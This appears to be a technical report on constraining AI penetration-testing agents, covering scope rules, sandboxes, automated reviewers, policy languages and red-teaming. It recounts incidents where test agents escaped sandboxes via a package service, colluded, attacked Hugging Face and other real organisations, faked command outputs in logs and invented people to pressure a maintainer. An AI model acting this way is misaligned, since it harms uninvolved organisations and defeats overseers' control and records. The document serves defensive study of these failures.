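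The mapper reads text from every server it finds, any of which could contain hidden instructions. If those instructions lead the mapper to request an exploit, the governor denies the request because the mapper has no exploitation module. The report writer is exposed to the same text through the other agents' notes, but it has no attack tools.

Agents can still mislead each other. A hijacked mapper could report a false finding that sends the web tester to somebody else's server. The governor therefore has to check the web tester's actions against the client's scope even when the instruction came from another agent.

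### What makers of testing agents disclose

Horizon3.ai's reference page *Attack Configuration* lists dozens of switches for NodeZero, its penetration-testing agent. A customer can separately turn off particular exploits, the extraction of stored passwords, the use of some kinds of discovered credentials, and the installation of remote access tools on machines that NodeZero has broken into. The switches apply to a whole test, not to individual agents within it. Even with every switch off, NodeZero still exploits most of the flaws it finds in an internal network test, using exploits vetted to have no operational impact on the target.

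Horizon3.ai offers the switches because some options slow a test down or could disrupt the client's systems. Its risk ratings measure only disruption. Extracting the passwords of a whole Windows domain therefore has a risk rating of "none" and is on by default, although it would probably rank near the top if the ratings measured misuse.

One NodeZero option for intercepting passwords on a network collects all available traffic "regardless of scope", while a narrower version stays within the scope the customer entered. Until 27 August 2026, NodeZero also tried any Amazon cloud credentials it discovered, and customers could not turn this off. A tester whose contract banned credential reuse could have breached it unintentionally.

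NodeZero has some hard-coded constraints too. When it tries common passwords on many accounts, the customer can allow between one and ten guesses per user in a set period. By default, it stops guessing passwords for a Windows domain if it finds three locked-out users there.

XBOW, another maker of testing agents, is clearer about which limits its software enforces. According to XBOW's *Scope configuration*, a customer can mark a domain to be attacked, visited without being attacked, or blocked. The second option lets the agent log in through an outside sign-on service without testing it. XBOW blocks unlisted domains at the network level.

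A customer can also give XBOW a list of features to leave alone, but the software treats the list only as priorities, and XBOW warns that the agent may still touch them. A client could easily mistake the word "exclusion" for a ban. For less clear-cut limits, XBOW has a separate safety-checker agent that checks planned actions against guidance extracted from the customer's instructions. The company advises customers to review this guidance because the extraction tends to be overcautious.

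AWS Security Agent, from Amazon's cloud division, lets customers exclude types of vulnerability and parts of a website from testing and assign each login to a particular domain, according to AWS's *Create a penetration test*. AWS blocks requests to unlisted destinations at the network level. It also mentions "deterministic guardrails" against risky behaviour such as overloading a site, but gives few details of the rules. Customers can't preview the agent's plan, but they can watch its logs and stop the test. They can also set a fixed limit on billable hours for AWS tests, according to Pulumi's software documentation.

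These pages explain what a customer can set for a test, but not which of a product's internal agents can use which tools. For example, XBOW describes a coordinator that directs thousands of agents, but doesn't say whether an agent searching for pages could also run an exploit. XBOW also offers a downloadable whitepaper on its controls, *Safety Guardrails in Autonomous Security Testing*. Its public documentation has improved since 2024, when the AI Agent Index listed it as unavailable.

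Because customers control most of these settings, the settings protect mainly against accidents and not against misuse.

### Why tool names are not enough

Switching off a module works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. Suppose the firm gives its mapper a shell for sorting scan results. The exploit tool is off, but the agent can write a short program that does the same job and run it in the shell. The governor then receives a request for a tool called "shell", which its rules allow.

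The operator could also write rules about commands. OpenAI's rules for Codex depend on how a command begins. For example, they allow commands that only view proposed code changes, while other commands may need approval. This works when the first few words determine what the command can do, but not for "python", which starts a program that could do almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with that word.

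Searching the text of a program for dangerous operations helps somewhat, but programmers can write the same operation in many ways. Limits on what a command can do are more reliable because they apply whatever the command is called. They can restrict, for example, which files it opens, which addresses it reaches and which credentials it uses.

A limit on destinations doesn't completely separate the scanning and exploitation modules, because a scan and an exploit can both consist of messages to the same permitted server. An agent with a shell and a connection to a server effectively has an exploitation module, to the extent that its model can write exploits. An operator who wants an agent that only scans should give it a scanner with fixed options and no shell.

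### Codex's permission profiles

Codex restricts agents with permission profiles, which OpenAI's *Permissions* defines as named sets of rules on what commands can read, write and reach over the network. *Permissions* labels the feature as beta. A profile for the web tester might let it write to a folder for the ticket-shop job, hide files that contain passwords and allow connections to two domains. Codex also has three built-in profiles: one allows only reading files, one also allows writing in the current project, and one removes the restrictions.

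The operating system enforces the file rules. On a Mac, Codex uses Apple's Seatbelt sandbox, and on Linux it uses bubblewrap and restrictions in the Linux kernel. If the model writes a program that tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system blocks the attempt. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, checks destinations against the domain rules. If the platform can't enforce a profile, Codex doesn't run the command, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default.

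When two file rules conflict, the more specific one wins, so a user can block the whole Documents folder and then reopen one folder inside it. With domains, a ban always overrides a permission, so someone writing a profile can't make the same kind of narrow exception for network destinations. The built-in project profile keeps the agent from editing Codex's own settings folder, which helps meet Anderson's condition about tampering.

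Profiles don't cover outside tools or the software that operates a browser, so these need their own controls. An agent can also save a script that a person or another program later runs outside the sandbox. This is a particular concern with a security agent because it may have saved a working exploit in a shared folder.

### Automatic review

When Codex needs to do something its sandbox doesn't allow, it can ask the user for approval. According to Trębacz and colleagues, if these requests are frequent, some users approve commands they don't understand, and others turn off the restrictions entirely.

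In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. This agent considers the user's request, the environment, the security policy and the likely consequences. The reviewer is separate from the main agent because a model trying to finish a task may treat approval as another obstacle.

OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use:

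| Stage | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |

Codex continued in a safer way after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. It therefore interrupted people three times instead of 720.

OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the work and the settings. Penetration testing would probably send many more actions to review, because attacking a client's server means reaching another machine at almost every step. The operator could put the client's servers inside the permitted boundary, but then the reviewer wouldn't see most of the attack.

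The reviewer approved 99% of requests, but this doesn't show that the approvals were right. OpenAI tested the reviewer separately on artificial examples of dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by transferring data or doing something irreversible. For prompt injection, it denied 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block.

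A 90.3% catch rate gives less protection over a long job. If an agent overstepped 20 times and the reviewer had an independent 90.3% chance of catching each attempt, at least one would get through about 87% of the time (1 − 0.903²⁰). Codex reduces this risk by stopping the agent after repeated denials.

OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do the damage inside the sandbox.

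### Languages for writing the rules

Ordinary contract language is too vague for a governor. For example, "Avoid disrupting the site" could forbid one large scan or a thousand small ones. Researchers have therefore developed policy languages, in which people or models write rules that software can apply exactly.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language whose rules have three main parts: a triggering event, a condition to check and an action to take if the condition is true. A rule for the ticket-shop test could run whenever the agent is about to log in, check whether the credential is missing from the approved list, and stop the agent if it is. Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can ask the user, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

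Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for an agent that runs code and tested them on 750 risky instructions. They report that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. They based the rules on descriptions of the same types of risk that they tested, so the result shows that the rule language can express useful limits, but it is weaker evidence about dangers they hadn't considered. The rules also flagged some harmless code. In one category, human reviewers judged all 24 flagged programs safe to run.

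The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, using a tenth of the risky instructions as examples. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest. Some misses came from rules that protected the files and folders named in the examples but not similar ones. In tests with a household robot, the model wrote a rule that was too broad. It turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.

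*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with rules that need to change during a job. A Progent policy lists permitted and forbidden tool calls, including their arguments. The software checks the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and denies any call that matches neither. A model writes the first policy from the user's instructions and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Hidden text on a website could cause this model to add a permission. To prevent this, Progent compares the tool calls the old policy allows, A(P), with those the proposed policy allows, A(P′). If every call in the new set is also in the old one, so that A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the change adds no permissions and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval. Progent makes the comparison with a solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can be true, so the result doesn't depend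 on a language model's judgement.

In the ticket-shop test, the agent might find that only two servers run the shop's website. Progent could then narrow the policy to those two without approval. If a hidden instruction led the model to propose adding the payment processor, the solver would classify the change as an expansion, and Progent would need approval before applying it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection attacks on agents that handle tasks such as banking, travel and office work. With an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent automatically approved every policy expansion in these tests, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, none of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes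 were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

Progent helps newer models less in absolute terms because they resist more attacks without it. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%.

These results may not carry over well to security agents. An assistant that books flights rarely needs to do what an attacker wants, so a policy can allow the booking and block the attack. But a penetration tester's normal work consists of actions that would count as attacks in other settings. On ASB, most failures of the model-written policies involved malicious tools that closely resembled legitimate ones, and such cases would probably be more common in a penetration test. Shi and colleagues also assume the user is honest, so their tests don't measure protection against misuse.

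Progent can give each agent in a group its own policy, which would suit the mapper and the web tester. But the researchers' test with several agents used one policy for the whole group, so it doesn't show how well separate policies work.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand and because attackers might manipulate a model that updates them. It recommends that a separate model evaluate the updates. Progent's solver prevents updates from silently expanding permissions, but a person or model that approves expansions can still make a bad decision. Hidden text might also cause Progent to remove permissions the agent needs to finish its job, though this would usually be much less harmful than an unauthorized attack.

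### Fixed rules compared with a reviewing model

Hard-coded constraints and reviewing models tend to fail in different situations:

| | Hard-coded constraint | Reviewing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | Gives the same answer whenever the request and facts are the same | May answer similar requests differently, and an attacker may persuade it |
| Coverage | Only conditions that someone has written as a rule | Can also consider purpose, context and likely harm |
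| Cost | Very little per check, but people must write and maintain the rules | A model call for each review |
| Unforeseen case | Denies it if denial is the default, unless a broad permission covers it | Makes a judgement, which may be wrong |

Checking fixed rules can be much faster than having a model review requests. AgentSpec took about 2.83 milliseconds to check the conditions for an action by the code agent, and at roughly that speed, 10,000 checks would take about half a minute. If a reviewing model took five seconds per request, which is only an assumption, the 720 reviews in OpenAI's snapshot would take an hour. That delay would matter during a test with a six-hour window.

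Denying by default safely handles many situations the developers didn't foresee, but not those that a broad permission already covers. Suppose a server at one of the ticket shop's permitted addresses also holds medical records for a clinic that rents space on it. A rule that checks only the address would let the agent read those records. A reviewing model might flag them as unrelated to the shop and block the action until a person has reviewed it.

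A reviewing model can also accept claims too readily. If the agent finds a document stating that the payment processor has agreed to be tested, the reviewer might treat that as permission. A fixed rule would still block the processor's address.

It therefore makes sense to enforce the client's scope with fixed rules and have a reviewer check the actions those rules allow. The reviewer should be able to deny an action or hold it for a person to review, but not override the scope. Codex's Auto-review has more power, because it can approve actions that the sandbox would otherwise block. Progent supports the stricter arrangement by letting an organization set a fixed policy whose bans no later policy can override.

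### Five actions under one scope

Suppose the ticket shop now wants the firm to test all its public servers. The written scope covers the 16 addresses from 203.0.113.16 to 203.0.113.31, except 203.0.113.20, where the payment processor runs a machine. The agent may test from midnight to six. It may log in with its two test accounts but must not use any credentials it finds. The shop also lists a few hostnames that it believes lead to these servers.

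Some products accept this kind of scope almost directly. MindFort, for example, lets customers include and exclude individual addresses and ranges. For this test, the governor applies the first matching rule from this list:

1. Deny any action outside the hours of midnight to six.
2. Deny any action that includes 203.0.113.20.
3. Deny any login that doesn't use one of the two test accounts.
4. Hold for a person any action whose time limit runs past six.
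5. Allow scans, exploits and logins if every destination is within the range of 16 addresses.
6. Deny everything else.

The governor looks up the address behind each hostname before it applies the rules. During the night, the agent proposes five actions:

| Time | Proposed action | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:10 | Scan 203.0.113.18 | Allow (rule 5) |
| 01:25 | Scan all 16 addresses | Deny (rule 2) |
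| 02:40 | Log in to 203.0.113.22 with a password from a configuration file | Deny (rule 3) |
| 03:15 | Test the shop's help-desk hostname, which leads to 198.51.100.7 | Deny (rule 6) |
| 05:50 | Run an exploit against 203.0.113.25 with a 30-minute limit | Hold (rule 4) |

The 01:25 scan shows why the governor must check every address in a request. If it checked only the first address, it would allow the scan and the agent would reach the payment processor. After the denial, the agent can request the 15 permitted addresses as two ranges, one on each side of the excluded machine.

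The agent can report the password it found at 02:40, but the shop won't learn whether the password still works. Rule 3 also works only if the governor can detect which credential the agent uses, and it may miss a password that the agent puts into a shell script. The harness can avoid this by storing the two test logins itself and giving the agent a login tool with no field for any other password. The agent would then have to work without a general shell.

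At 05:50, the human tester can't approve the full 30 minutes, because only the shop can extend the testing hours. The tester can cut the time limit to ten minutes or wait until the next night. The harness also has to stop the action when the time runs out, because the governor's decision comes before the action starts.

The 03:15 request is the easiest to get wrong. The help desk's hostname contains the shop's name and appears in the written scope, but an outside company runs the help desk on its own server. A rule that checked only the hostname would let the agent attack a company that never agreed to a test.

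Existing products leave some of this checking to the customer. XBOW's domain rules apply to hostnames, so the customer has to find out who runs the server behind each one. Codex's default settings block hostnames that lead to local or private addresses, but that protection wouldn't cover the help desk, which has a public address. AWS asks customers to prove that they control a domain, but says its usual methods don't require separate proof for each subdomain. The shop could therefore pass the check for its main domain even though the help desk's subdomain leads to another company's server.

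Ownership checks can fail too. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that the researcher Richard Fan got AWS Security Agent to test websites its user didn't control. IANS recommends rechecking ownership before every target and action. A hostname's address can also change between the governor's check and the agent's connection, so the harness should connect to the exact address the governor checked.

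Checking addresses can also block legitimate work. Many websites use a content delivery network, which serves pages to visitors from its own machines. If the ticket shop used one, its main hostname would lead to an address outside the 16, and rule 6 would deny a test that the shop had requested. The tester would then have to confirm that the network's operator allows such tests and add an exception for that hostname alone.

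## Confining an agent to its authorized targets

A governor can check only the actions that reach it. If an agent takes control of the machine that runs its harness, it can act without the governor's approval. The operator therefore needs barriers around the agent that still work after it has compromised a system inside them. Security agents are harder to contain than most software because their work requires the same skills they would need to escape.

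### A sandbox for a skilled intruder

Suppose the firm testing the ticket shop expects its agent to try to leave its sandbox. Many sandboxes are containers, which keep programs apart but share the kernel, the core of the host computer's operating system. An agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel can take over the host and every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software separating the virtual machine from the host. The firm should create a new virtual machine for each job and delete it afterwards, so that one agent can't leave tools or passwords for the next.

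A firewall outside the virtual machine should block every outgoing connection except those to the shop's 15 permitted addresses. If the firewall ran inside, an agent with administrator rights could switch it off. The agent also needs software, and it could reach the internet through any service that downloads this for it. The firm can avoid this by installing the tools before the job starts. The harness needs a connection to the model's provider, so it should run on a separate machine and only send commands into the sandbox.

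The sandbox should have no connection to the firm's email, its client files or its other jobs. The shop should set the two test logins to expire at six in the morning, when the test ends. Short-lived credentials help only if the agent can't issue itself new ones, so the key that signs them should be on a machine the agent can't reach.

The firm also needs a reliable record of what the agent did. An agent that controls its own machine can falsify the records kept there, so the firewall should keep a separate record of connections. Both sets of records should go to a server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The firm should also be able to stop the agent from outside its machine, by cutting off the network and revoking the logins. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because it may have left a program running somewhere else.

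Even a perfect sandbox cannot stop an agent from using a real target to reach other systems. Suppose the agent breaks into one of the shop's servers, as the shop asked. If that server has its own connection to the payment processor, the agent can now use it. The firm's firewall would record only permitted traffic between the sandbox and the shop. The shop has to prevent this itself, by blocking the server's outgoing connections during the test or by giving the agent a copy of the server to attack.

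### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure the hacking ability of several models. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had turned its classifiers off.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access and installed software through Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which fetched packages from outside for the agents. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service and used its connection to reach the internet. The limit OpenAI had set depended heavily on this one shared service.

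Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the same service to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

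Running tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did, makes a sandbox much more likely to fail. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰). Once the agents could share what they learned, all of them could use a way out that one had found.

On 10 July, one agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets on the platform.

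OpenAI and METR describe the motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out the hidden strings they were supposed to capture within hours of starting to communicate, but held off submitting them because they believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in an unintended way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs there.

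METR's explanation is more convincing, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get around a check they were worried about, but as METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

Many of them also had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

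### Missed warnings and a late discovery

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. By 26 May, agents in training had used the package repository to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it.

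The agents' heavy use of the repository made it crash on 4 July. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and removed the login the agents had shared. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within minutes of midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and they soon found further flaws in the rebuilt service. Even after the repairs, a single service was still connected to both the agents and the outside world.

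Hugging Face, whose monitoring system uses language models to pick out suspicious activity from security records, noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it later recovered about 17,600 of their actions. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

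OpenAI made the connection only after a separate alert on 19 July. That day, agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's cloud systems. One group had regained administrator control of the package repository with a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left behind. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI had a working stop control throughout the attack, but Hugging Face had ended the intrusion six days before the 19 July alert.

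The two investigations also report different findings about the logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. All the cases it noticed were small tests, but it warns that more skilful tampering could have escaped its search. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an operator shouldn't rely on a transcript that passes through a machine the agent might control.

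METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the main model involved and relied on often-unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes were adequate.

### Anthropic's open internet connection

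OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Irregular, the outside evaluator that later tested Astra, had built the test environments. The prompts stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

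The network limit was therefore misconfigured, and the agents didn't have to bypass it. Anthropic also hadn't given them a scope, as the prompts didn't say where the agents could look for the hidden string they were supposed to retrieve.

In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

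Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. In a later assessment, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It now attributes their behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task.

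An experiment with Mythos 5 supports the change. Anthropic restarted the model from different points in its original run and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it first seemed, because that model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

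Opus 4.7 responded better to information about permission, attacking significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the work. A clear written scope might therefore have prevented some of these attacks, but Mythos 5's behaviour shows why an operator shouldn't depend on one.

Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident among them, a January 2026 break-in involving an early version of Opus 4.6 that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Complete logs are of limited use if nobody reads them, or if the people searching them are wrong about which machines were online.

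### Live internet access in 122 test runs

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI wanted the agents to work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker, so it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance.

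Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. These rates aren't a fair comparison of the two models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had some written rules but no technical limit to keep the agents from out-of-scope targets. The agents didn't have to break out of AISI's sandbox to reach those targets, and they never did. OpenAI adds that the task prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, but had no rules on using the open internet.

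Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. The mistake can't explain every case of agents exceeding the scope, because some did so even in runs with correct instructions.

AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general monitoring system flagged unusual data leaving the network. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The stop control worked once staff used it, but no system monitored the tests for out-of-scope actions as they ran. A second testing firm disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

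### Pauses, restored limits and better monitoring

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and initially denied all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and kept many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to environments with its strictest safeguards, starting with safety and alignment work.

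Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by earning rewards for completing tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand, while others needed an updated classifier.

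According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic resumed external tests of unreleased models under new rules and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It asked outside testers to use hardened sandboxes, check their security before starting, set an explicit scope and monitor tests in real time.

A pause gives a developer time but doesn't remove the cause of an incident. The other changes match the known causes to different degrees:

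| Cause | Change | How well it addresses the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents got out through a shared package service | Removed the service from the research sandboxes and added two independent layers of network control | Directly, though other shared services remain |
| Irregular's test environments were online by mistake | Security checks before an outside test begins | Directly, if somebody tries the connection instead of asking whether it is closed |
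| AISI's agents could reach any site | Detailed network controls, and a justification for each decision to allow internet access | Directly |
| OpenAI's staff saw warnings but let the tests continue | A duty to pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Partly, because a monitor must first raise the alarm |
| Some tasks had no permitted solution | AISI checks that tasks are solvable; Anthropic repairs or removes training tasks that reward bad behaviour | Partly, because it can be hard to tell an impossible task from a difficult one |
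| Models were willing to exceed their scope | More alignment training | Uncertain |

OpenAI now uses technical controls to stop high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly. Some of these workloads can still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. This is much safer than live access, but it needs careful testing. In May, agents used an earlier web-cache service at OpenAI, which was meant for reading pages, to create a repository on Hugging Face.

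The 30-minute rule would have changed what happened on 27 June if a monitor had classed the scan as serious. The on-call team could then have let the run continue only after establishing that the alert was false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. Stopping a test would then depend less on someone being awake, but the software would also end some harmless tests.

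Both companies have expanded their monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the comparison already knowing what to look for. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the same behaviour.

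Better instructions and training can also reduce the number of attempts. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its ordinary Codex harness and instructions could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate with its plainer research prompts. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. Seven might still have been enough, since a single agent found and shared the first working credentials.

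Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate was roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. Even so, a 30% rate is far too high for an operator to rely on the model's judgement.

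Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The Hugging Face breach supports this view, since the agents got through a barrier using previously unknown flaws. The other incidents give more reason for confidence in ordinary security work. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended, and a firewall that allowed traffic only to the simulated networks would have stopped AISI's agents from contacting the open-source maintainer.

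That ordinary work is still difficult to get right. In its later Zero Energy tests, AISI kept the agents off the internet, which closed the route its agents had used in July, but that range still had a misconfigured router.

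## Testing whether the limits hold

Developers discovered several of the failures described above only after agents had reached real systems. Testing can reveal weak limits sooner, but misuse and unsanctioned action need different tests. A jailbreak test measures whether a determined user can get help that the provider prohibits, while a scope test measures whether an agent stays within its authorized scope when nobody has told it to leave.

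In a jailbreak test based on the ticket shop, the evaluator poses as a thief and tries to talk the model into attacking the site. In a scope test, the evaluator gives the agent a legitimate task, leaves the payment processor's key where the agent will find it, and records whether the agent uses it. A model that passes the jailbreak test might still fail the scope test.

### Searching for jailbreaks

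In expert red-teaming, skilled people act as adversaries, attack a model's safeguards and report which attacks work, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses and test again. OpenAI had experts and outside testers look for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards. AISI, which had privileged access, found jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards, often within hours.

Experts are especially useful for noticing how small weaknesses combine. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by the US testing centre CAISI. CAISI's team found two new security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have given someone control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session.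 An evaluator checking each protection separately would probably have missed this attack.

Experts can try only so many attacks, so developers also automate the search. An attacking model writes a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts its next attempt. OpenAI trained one such model, GPT-Red, with reinforcement learning to help it discover new strategies. For GPT-5.6, the company searched for universal jailbreaks using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

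An automated attacker may keep finding the kinds of jailbreak it already knows. If the developer also uses it to train the model, a good score against that attacker doesn't show how the model would handle a different one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in the company's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker OpenAI had kept out of training. Astra still refused at high rates, but its lead over older models is harder to interpret because OpenAI had the attackers write the prompts to beat those models.

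A model that resists 98% of single attempts to get unsafe help has only about a 36% chance of resisting 50 in a row, if the attempts are independent. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra with attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any allowed attempt.

The same applies to prompt injection, where the attacker is an outsider rather than the user. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra with Astra's safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate over 15 attempts is more useful than the rate for one when an agent spends all night reading material from hostile servers.

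OpenAI ran jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that customers face. These tests show how well the refusal training works, but the complete product needs to be attacked too. One way to arrange this is a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws and usually pays for good reports. Anthropic opened one on the platform HackerOne for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such a programme attracts people the company would never have thought to hire, but criminals who find a jailbreak have a strong incentive not to report it, so a month with few reports is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

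Developers also have to repeat the tests for every new version, because a newer model can be worse at resisting misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both models, which were better at hacking than earlier ones, "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

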